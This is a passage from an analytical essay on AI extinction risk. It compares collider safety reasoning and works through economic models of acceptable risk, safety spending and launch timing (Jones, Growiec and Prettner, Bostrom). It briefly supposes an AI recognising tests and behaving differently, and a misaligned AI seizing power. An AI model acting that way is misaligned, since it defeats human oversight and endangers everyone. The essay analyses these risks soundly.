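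But physicists ruled out their catastrophes, or came close, using a natural experiment that the universe had repeated about 10³¹ times. AI researchers have no equivalent, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. The nearest natural comparison may be the spread of humans, which was bad for many large animals. Existing AI systems are more like earlier, weaker accelerators, whose safety is reassuring only if greater power doesn't bring new dangers. Physicists had evidence that it wouldn't in the case of strangelets. Ellis and colleagues explain that strangelets become harder to make as collision energy rises, so the LHC was safer in this respect than RHIC. With AI, people are worried about greater capability itself.

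The weakness in the cosmic-ray argument also has a counterpart in AI. Natural collisions had energies like the LHC's, but their products moved at different speeds, so physicists had to find another kind of evidence. Tests of AI systems resemble real use in many ways, but they don't offer a real chance to take power. An AI system, unlike a proton, might also recognize a test and behave differently because of it.

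The physicists also had settled theories. Bethe could calculate how quickly hot air loses energy, and others could check his work. No comparable theory predicts what goals an AI system will have after training, or how it will act on them once it is much more capable. A confident claim that such a system is safe therefore has much weaker support than Bethe's claim did, though this doesn't make disaster likely.

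Finally, the estimated probabilities are much higher for AI. Kent and the RHIC physicists argued over limits such as 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, and both sides thought the true risk was probably zero. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% is 5,000 times the larger of those limits. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark and three of his students proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of an extremely powerful AI, and Tegmark put it at 90%.

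With probabilities this large, allowing for flawed arguments can move an estimate in either direction. Take a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.01%, but admits a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 10% risk if it is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

The skeptic's real estimate should be about 1%, a hundred times higher. Now take a pessimist who puts the risk at 95%, but admits a 30% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk if there is one:

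0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.70

The pessimist should come down to about 70%. Near-certainty of doom is as vulnerable to an unnoticed mistake as near-certainty of safety.

AI compares favorably with colliders in one respect, because an AI that isn't yet capable of taking over may misbehave in ways that people can study, while a dangerous strangelet would give no warning and no second chance. But the LHC's physicists had also planned for early evidence. Ellis and colleagues expected the first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei to test the main assumption behind their argument about strangelets.

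### Price's low bar and Pascal's mugging

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible catastrophe is, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. Price, a philosopher who used to direct an AI research center at Cambridge, wrote the paper after *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He objects that the editors dismissed the risk without anything like the evidence needed to do so, though he doesn't say they were wrong about it.

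He compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove much more than the defense because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With AI, wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than wrongly investigating it, so the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Kent would presumably find that limit too high, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. The typical researcher's estimate of 5% is 500,000 times higher than Price's limit.

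An obvious objection to Price's principle is that it would require us to act on any far-fetched fear if the stakes were large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to cause some unimaginable harm unless you hand over your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you give his threat, he can name a harm so large that paying him has the higher expected value. Reasoning that requires you to pay must be flawed, and a principle that took every imaginable catastrophe seriously could be exploited in the same way.

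Price grants that this is a reasonable point, and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he doesn't think the objection applies to AI, because the probabilities experts give are nowhere near tiny. This is a good answer, because the objection also wouldn't apply to an engineer's warning that a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing.

This argument depends on the experts' numbers being meaningful, though. A skeptic might raise a stronger objection, that the 5% is no better than Compton's three in a million, a guess that people repeat because it sounds like a calculation. But if the 5% is only a guess, the true risk could be higher as well as lower, and the skeptic would still need an argument as good as Bethe's to show that it is as low as 1 in 10 million.

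Price also sets a bar only for taking a risk seriously, not for deciding whether to accept it. Airlines accept a small chance of a crash because people want to travel. Whether anyone should accept a larger chance of catastrophe from AI depends partly on what they would gain.

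## What humanity stands to gain

Supporters of advanced AI expect four main gains: faster science and medicine, longer healthy lives, much higher incomes, and protection against other catastrophes. Amodei, who also warns about the dangers, made unusually specific forecasts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about health and income in roughly the first five to ten years after what he calls "powerful AI" arrives. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that an aligned superintelligence could also help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

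| Gain | Forecast | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10; cancer cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | Cancer registries |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness | Recovery rates |
| Longer lives | Human lifespan doubles to about 150 | Death rates at each age |
| Income | Poor countries pass the present level of rich ones | Income per person |
| Protection | Less danger from war, bioweapons and other threats | Hard to check, because success means that nothing happens |

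Amodei calls his forecasts, including a human lifespan of 150 years, guesses and expects many details to be wrong. He points out that life expectancy already rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that gain came from fewer children dying, while a lifespan of 150 would require slowing aging, which drugs have done in rats but not yet in people. Confirming that people live to 150 would take a lifetime, but if 80-year-olds began to die at the rate of today's 60-year-olds, health statistics would show it within a year or two.

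He is "hopeful, though not confident" about incomes in poor countries. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. To reach the present American level, African output per person would have to grow by about 44% a year for ten years, or about 13% a year for 30 years. Even the 13% rate is faster than China managed during its long boom.

Protection from other dangers is the most doubtful of the four gains, because AI can help attackers as well as defenders. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favor peace. The value of protection also depends on how large the other dangers are. Freitas-Groff put none of the other known threats above 0.06%, so removing them all would hardly make up for a 5% risk from AI. Protection would be worth more if new technologies are making the other dangers grow, as Bostrom believes.

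### A century of biology in a decade

The powerful AI that Amodei describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for weeks and direct people and laboratory robots. Millions of copies could run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines these copies doing nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new instruments.

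He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them much sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and some can't begin until others have finished.

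The example supports his claim about discovery better than his claim about medicine. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could work as a gene-editing tool, but regulators didn't approve a treatment based on it until late 2023.

Present AI fits parts of Amodei's definition, such as working alone for long stretches, but probably not all of it, so his five to ten years may not have started. In the meantime, drug trials offer some early evidence. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval in the United States by October 2026, but two candidates have produced encouraging results:

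- **Rentosertib** treats a disease that scars the lungs. Generative AI proposed both the protein to block and the molecule that blocks it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. A larger trial began in September 2026, with the main results due around October 2029.
- **Zasocitinib** treats psoriasis. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on a placebo. US regulators should decide on it in early 2027. Its discoverers used machine learning together with physics simulations, and their head of research objects to calling it the first AI drug.

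There have also been failures, including a candidate for the nerve disease ALS. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but may lose that advantage later. An advantage in phase 1 alone wouldn't help much. Normally about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and up to 30% of the rest pass phase 3. If AI raised the first figure to 90% and changed nothing else, the share that passed all three would rise only from 7% to 9%:

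0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.07

0.90 × 0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.09

In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years. The trials so far fit that view, but they are weak evidence about what present AI can do, because the drugs now in late trials began with much older AI systems. Zasocitinib, for example, was identified in 2020.

### How much richer people might become

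Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected many of their estimates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Daron Acemoglu's is among the lowest. He expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thinks most of the tasks it could take over are of low value or too hard for it to do reliably. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a total gain of 20% over a decade, or about 1.8% a year, roughly 25 times Acemoglu's estimate. It extrapolates from experiments on professional tasks and assumes that each year's better models will keep cutting the time a task takes by 8%.

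Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median forecast among 69 of them was for US growth of 2.5% a year. When they were asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median rose only to 3.5%. They were very unsure about that case, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

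Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that slow steps in production will hold back growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their main forecast has output only 4% higher by 2040. But in their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by then. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks even this is too low and expects at least 30%. The economist Anton Korinek has modeled a world after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

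| Forecast | Yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Median economist, assuming rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, by 2040 | 13% | 6 years |
| Korinek's model after AGI | Over 18% | 4 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | At least 30% | Under 3 years |

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes most of this disagreement to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists don't. The survey suggests this is only part of the explanation, since most economists still expected moderate growth even when they assumed extremely capable AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what such AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

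AI's economic effects have been small so far. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, so buying it adds little to American output. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not what AI helps people produce. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues also find small effects, and think the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

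A more hopeful reading is that companies have to reorganize before a new technology makes them more productive. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford expert argues that these gains have already started. Furman thinks most firms haven't yet adopted AI widely, while perhaps 10% have made big gains. He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that he expects yearly productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. After 25 years, that extra point would make an hour of work about 28% more productive than it would otherwise be. This would be a large gain by ordinary standards, but far too small to make poor countries rich within a decade.

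### What intelligence can't speed up

Many economists expect moderate growth because production depends on its slowest steps, which Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls "weak links". A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Suppose a new drug takes five years of research and seven years of trials and approval. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5:

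5 ÷ 10 + 7 = 7.5

Even instant research would leave seven years. Anyone who wants the drug much sooner has to shorten the trials.

Amodei thinks AI could transform medicine within a decade, even with clinical trials. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, and regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months. If each drug took about a year and scientists tested many at once, a decade could be enough. This argument is convincing for infections, where a drug's effect shows quickly, but less so for slow diseases and aging. There, a drug might take decades to prove itself unless scientists find early measurements that reliably predict how long people will live. Some side effects also take years to appear, however well a drug is designed.

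The need for physical construction could slow an AI takeover, but it would also slow the benefits. Economists in the survey noted that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Some problems also lack data. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few experiments to choose between them, so a superintelligence might first have to help build a bigger accelerator.

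A treatment also has to reach the people who need it. Health campaigns eradicated smallpox, so Amodei is optimistic that AI could help distribute new medicines, though people may refuse even treatments that work. He is less confident about spreading economic growth, because corruption and weak institutions stand in the way.

Jones points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. A new medicine helps nobody until every step from the laboratory to the patient works, but someone who uses AI to attack a bank or a virology laboratory may need to break only one link in its security.

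### Benefits without a superintelligence

These gains are a reason to build a superintelligence only if people couldn't get them from something safer. Amodei's forecast supports building one less than it first appears to, because each copy of his powerful AI needs to be only somewhat smarter than the best scientists. Most of the acceleration comes from how fast the copies work and how many there are. But millions of fast copies working together might amount to a superintelligence, and they could be dangerous even if they fell short of one. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, for example, doesn't require a superintelligence.

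Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, argue that humanity doesn't have to choose between building such AI now and never building it. They think never building it would be a tragedy, but they want to wait until people can do it safely. Until then, they recommend ordinary medical research, such as work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and specialized AI to speed it up. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

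Specialized AI has already done important work. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and it lacks the general abilities it would need to plan a takeover. But a tool that speeds up one step of research leaves the others as slow as before, which is why Amodei wants AI that can do the whole job. Slow steps would also limit what a superintelligence could add. If clinical trials are the main obstacle, replacing a very good AI researcher with a vastly better one won't save much time. A superintelligence would help far more if it could remove that obstacle, for instance by simulating the human body so accurately that most trials became unnecessary, but nobody knows whether it could.

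Brain preservation is a much less certain alternative. No one has ever revived a preserved person, and very few people have arranged to be preserved. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. If they are right, preservation might make delaying such an AI less deadly, but preserved people would still need the AI to revive them.

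The usual objection to delaying superintelligence is that people would die in the meantime. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that delay saves lives overall because a rushed superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This follows if disaster is nearly certain, as they believe. If the chance of disaster is about 3%, as Adelstein estimates, those people would probably survive the launch, but some of them would die during a delay. Even then, the delay would not be responsible for all 170,000 deaths a day, because ordinary medicine and weaker AI would prevent some of them, and even a superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to patients.

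In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says he would rather "find the cure for cancer a bit later" than risk everyone's lives and freedom. How much people would lose by waiting depends on their age and the length of the delay. A healthy ten-year-old could wait 30 years and still benefit from the cure, but most 80-year-olds would not live that long.

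## How much extinction risk growth and longer lives could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), Jones, the economist behind the argument about weak links, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of growth. He imagines an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year if all goes well, but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The 10% is far more than most economists expect, so the assumption favors AI.

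His estimates of the extinction risk that growth and longer lives could justify run from about 2% to more than 90%, depending mostly on how much people gain from becoming very rich and whether AI also helps them live longer.

### Why extra income matters less and less

Economists use "utility" for how good a person's life is for that person. They usually assume that it rises more slowly the more people already have, so that a first refrigerator matters more than a fourth television. Jones writes it as:

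u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is yearly consumption, scaled so that today's American average is 1. The number γ (gamma) sets how fast the curve flattens, and ū sets its height. Death has a utility of zero. If γ is 2 and ū is 7, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. The average American has a utility of 6. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

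Economists call γ "risk aversion" because people with a flatter curve gain less from winning a bet than they lose from losing it. If a coin flip would either double your consumption for life or halve it, you wouldn't care whether you took the bet at γ = 1, where the formula turns into a logarithm, but you would refuse it at γ = 2. Even if the prize were infinite consumption, you would only break even at γ = 2, since the average of your utility if you win (7) and if you lose (5) is 6, the same as without the bet. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough growth can make up for almost any risk.

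The ceiling of 7 comes from how much Americans pay for safety. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, which is $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. When γ is 2, a small increase in consumption from today's average adds utility one for one, so a year of life must have a utility of 6, which puts the ceiling at 7.

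### The cutoff, step by step

Write U₀ for total welfare without AI, U_AI for total welfare if the AI works, and δ for the chance that it kills everyone. Building it is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U_AI is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk, or risk cutoff, is therefore:

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U_AI

Jones finds the totals by adding up utility over all future years, counting each year about 2% less than the one before. One percentage point of that discount is the yearly chance of dying, and the other is impatience minus an allowance for births, which add people to enjoy the later years.

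At γ = 2, the total has two parts. A steady utility of 7 a year adds up to 7/0.02 = 350. From this Jones subtracts the 1/c term, which shrinks by 2% a year through discounting and by another 2% as people get richer:

U₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

With 10% growth, the second part shrinks much faster:

U_AI = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Making growth five times faster forever raises welfare by only about 5%, because people already have most of what makes life valuable. If the AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, welfare would rise to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

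Jones repeats the calculation for other levels of risk aversion, and for an AI that also halves the death rate:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With log utility (γ = 1), people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for a chance at infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. The objection seems right, because a theory that implies people should accept a 99% chance of extinction to become infinitely rich probably overstates the value of money.

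At γ = 2, the cutoff for growth alone is almost the same as the typical AI researcher's 5% estimate, but the match means little because that estimate doesn't assume that anyone builds the AI.

### Rich and poor gamblers

Jones also has a simpler model, in which people can run the AI for a while and then switch it off permanently. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, and this value rises as people get richer. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, at which point the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the 10% gain.

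With log utility, it rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so they should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risks. He argues that nobody knows the risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%, yet that difference could change the best policy from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all.

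The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI even if they agree about all the facts. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is that consumption as a multiple of the American average. For someone on half the average that is 2.5, and for someone on twice the average it is 13. With a 1% yearly risk and a limit of ten, the first person should want to run the AI and the second should want it left off. Most of the world's people live on much less than half the American average. The people deciding whether to build the AI mostly live on far more than twice the average, so one might expect them to be more cautious. In slides for a 2025 talk, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

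### Why longer lives change the answer

Suppose the AI also cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. In the model this doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Later years now count only 1.5% less than the year before, because more people live to see them:

U_AI = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458

The cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower death rate. If the AI halved it but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%.

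The ceiling of 7 limits the value of extra income but not of extra years. A second century of life is about as good as the first, so living twice as long is worth nearly twice as much. Jones says that extinction and medicine are "in the same units" because one takes away years of life and the other adds them. A person who will otherwise die of cancer has reason to care about their chance of dying from any cause.

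Doubling life expectancy is a demanding assumption, even for an AI that Amodei would call powerful. With his forecast of 150 years, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 21%. The cutoff would be even lower if ordinary medicine or specialized AI provided some of the extra years anyway.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the discount rate to slightly below the birth rate and again considers infinite consumption with γ at 2. If the death rate stays the same, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose and people would eventually have become rich without AI. But if AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%.

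A cutoff of 91% is suspiciously high. At the lower discount rate, each later year counts 0.55% less than the year before without the AI but only 0.05% less with it, so the AI makes a constant stream of utility worth eleven times as much. This happens because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed. When fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, and the model counts all the additional people as a benefit.

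He argues that this isn't essential, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. In that case, people who don't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50%. So the medicine alone can justify a large risk, but the 91% figure also needs a population that keeps growing faster and a moral view on which more people is better.

### What the gamble leaves out

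In Jones's main model, the AI is dangerous only on the first day, and if humanity survives that, it is perfectly safe from then on. If a superintelligence could instead turn against people at any time, growth of 10% would justify a continuing extinction risk of only about 0.1% a year at γ = 2. If the death rate also halved, falling by half a percentage point, the limit would rise by exactly that amount, to about 0.6%. This isn't a strict standard, since a risk of 0.6% a year adds up to a 45% chance of extinction within a century. But a yearly risk of 1%, which many people might regard as small, would exceed that limit.

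Giving death a utility of zero only sets the scale's zero point, which doesn't in itself affect the result. The assumption that death is the only bad outcome matters more. If a catastrophe instead left everyone alive with half of today's welfare, as some kinds of disempowerment might, the cutoff for growth alone at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 9%. If people survived in conditions as bad as life today is good, the cutoff would fall to 2.5%.

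The value of a year of life is also uncertain. Agencies infer it largely from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs, and the estimate may not apply to a gamble with everyone's life. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, the 4.9% cutoff would rise to 8.7%. If it were worth twelve, the cutoff would fall to 2.6%. The cutoff would also be lower if growth went mostly to people who were already rich, since they benefit least from an extra dollar.

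A deeper problem, which Jones acknowledges, is that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. But the certain death of 10% would leave more than 7 billion people to mourn, rebuild and have children, while the 10% chance of extinction could leave nobody. Most people think this difference matters a great deal. If they are right, the acceptable risk of extinction is lower than the figures in the table, though we can't calculate how much lower from the model.

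Finally, Jones's model assumes that the AI is built either now or never. Jones grants that it may be best to wait while research makes the AI safer, and to apply the cutoff only when waiting no longer helps. In that case, a risk below the cutoff would mean that building the AI is better than never having it, but not necessarily that it should be built today.

### A second model with much lower cutoffs

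Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method and find that people should accept far less risk. Their AI does every economically valuable task better than humans and takes over the important decisions. In one of their cases it raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and people discount the future by 3% a year. If the whole risk comes at the moment of takeover, the cutoffs compare with Jones's as follows:

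| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth | Jones: 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 35% (at 1.01) |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Not reported |
| 2 | About 0.001% | 4.9% |

The two models give roughly similar results with log utility, but at γ = 2 their results differ by a factor of more than 4,000, even though Growiec and Prettner assume much faster growth. This is because Growiec and Prettner treat life today as already very good. They set utility at zero for someone at a bare minimum of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 2, this puts people within 0.002% of the highest utility they could ever reach, so growth can add almost nothing.

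It also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's estimate. If a person consumes $40,000 a year, that values one year of their life at almost $1.9 billion, and nobody behaves as if this were true. Jones's figure is more believable because he fits it to what people pay to avoid dying. Even at a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, their model values a year of life at about 430 years of consumption. With their growth and discount rates, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 8%.

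An AI might serve people well for decades and then stop, because its goals changed or because nobody could correct a mistake in them. Growiec and Prettner ask how long certain extinction would have to be delayed for people to accept it in return for 30% growth until then. The answer is 42 years after the takeover with log utility, and 196 years with a risk aversion of 1.5.

In the model, people would agree to certain extinction in 196 years because of the 3% discount rate. At that rate, everything after those 196 years makes up only about 0.28% of the value of a steady future, which is also the immediate extinction risk they would accept. Anyone who thinks that people in the 23rd century matter as much as those living now will reject this bargain, and should also be wary of the other cutoffs that rest on the same rate.

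Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, with log utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice would be severe at first. But at 30% growth, consumption grows eightfold in about seven years, so people would reach each later level of consumption about seven years later than they otherwise would.

Like Jones, they suspect that the people who decide may be less cautious than the public. The choice could fall to a few leaders of AI companies, whose careers suggest they like risk more than most people do, and who may feel that their competitors leave them no alternative.

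### How much to spend on safety

If somebody will build the AI anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it less dangerous. Jones (2025) starts with a simple calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the yearly American GDP of about $85,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, this would be roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

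The arithmetic assumes that money can remove the whole risk. In Jones's main case, however, the risk is 1% over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. The value of future generations is not included in any of this.

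But the main result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count only one year of lost consumption against ten years of spending. If it counted all ten years, the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in Jones's main case would be zero.

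The argument for spending a lot can still hold, but only if the risk is higher or the research is more effective. If the risk is 5% and everything else stays the same, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety. The best level of spending is then around 8% of GDP a year, even with the cost counted in full.

The assumption about effectiveness may also be too pessimistic for the first few billion dollars. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That figure is old, but even a hundred times as much would be under 0.02% of American GDP, so there may still be cheap and useful work that nobody has paid for. One percent of GDP for a single year is $850 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending that much would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's chance of being killed by 1 in 12,000.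 It is still unclear whether safety research can do that, and Jones ended his talk by asking what evidence there is.

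## Building now, later or never

Jones mostly compares building a powerful AI immediately with never having it. Bostrom asks how long people should wait if waiting makes a superintelligence safer but some of them die in the meantime. He takes a person-affecting view, meaning he counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient in reply to writers who liken building a superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but the patient is in danger either way. He may have only months to live without surgery, and surgery could either kill him today or give him many healthy years. The right time to operate depends on how fast his heart is failing and whether a more skillful surgeon will soon be available. Similarly, everyone now alive is likely to die within decades if nobody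 builds a superintelligence, so Bostrom thinks people should weigh the danger of building one against the danger of not building one.

### Now or never

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

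(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and q₀ are the yearly death rate and the quality of a year of life before a successful launch, and m₁ and q₁ are the same quantities after it. If life also became twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. If the AI added only 20 years and life was no better, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is close to the 29% Jones gets for an AI that halves the death rate.

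Most of the 1,400 years are in the distant future, so the 97% figure depends on counting a year many centuries from now as fully as next year. Bostrom's later models mostly discount the future by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18.2 present years and one of 1,400 years about 32.6, so the cutoff falls to 44%:

1 − 18.2 / 32.6 ≈ 0.44

The 97% figure also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only 1% of people got it and the rest still had 40 years to live, average life expectancy would be 53.6 years and the cutoff would be 25%, even without discounting.

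In these formulas x is the chance of extinction, not of misalignment. Bostrom adds that, on his assumptions, even a superintelligence certain to be misaligned might be worth launching, because it might not kill everyone. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people. But the survivors would depend on the AI that had taken power from them for their 1,400 good years, and an AI that cared just enough to keep people alive might not cure aging.

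### How long to wait

People can also launch later. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but some people die during that year. A simplified calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose that a year's delay lowers the risk p by a fraction k, that people die at a yearly rate m, and that each person cares only about living to see a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as:

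k × p > m × (1 − p)

The left side is how much a year of safety work improves the odds. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The two sides are equal, and it is time to launch, when:

p = m / (m + k)

With a death rate of 2.5% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches 20%. If it starts at 50%, a year of waiting gains 5 percentage points and loses 1.25, so they should wait about nine years, until the risk falls to 20%. If it starts at 5%, a year of waiting gains only half a point and loses 2.4, so they should launch at once.

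This calculation ignores the value of life before the launch. Bostrom's own formula includes it, and gives a best delay of:

t = ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

Here p₀ is the starting risk, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, which is 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the answer is 9.4 years. Bostrom gives the best delay for many other combinations:

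| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
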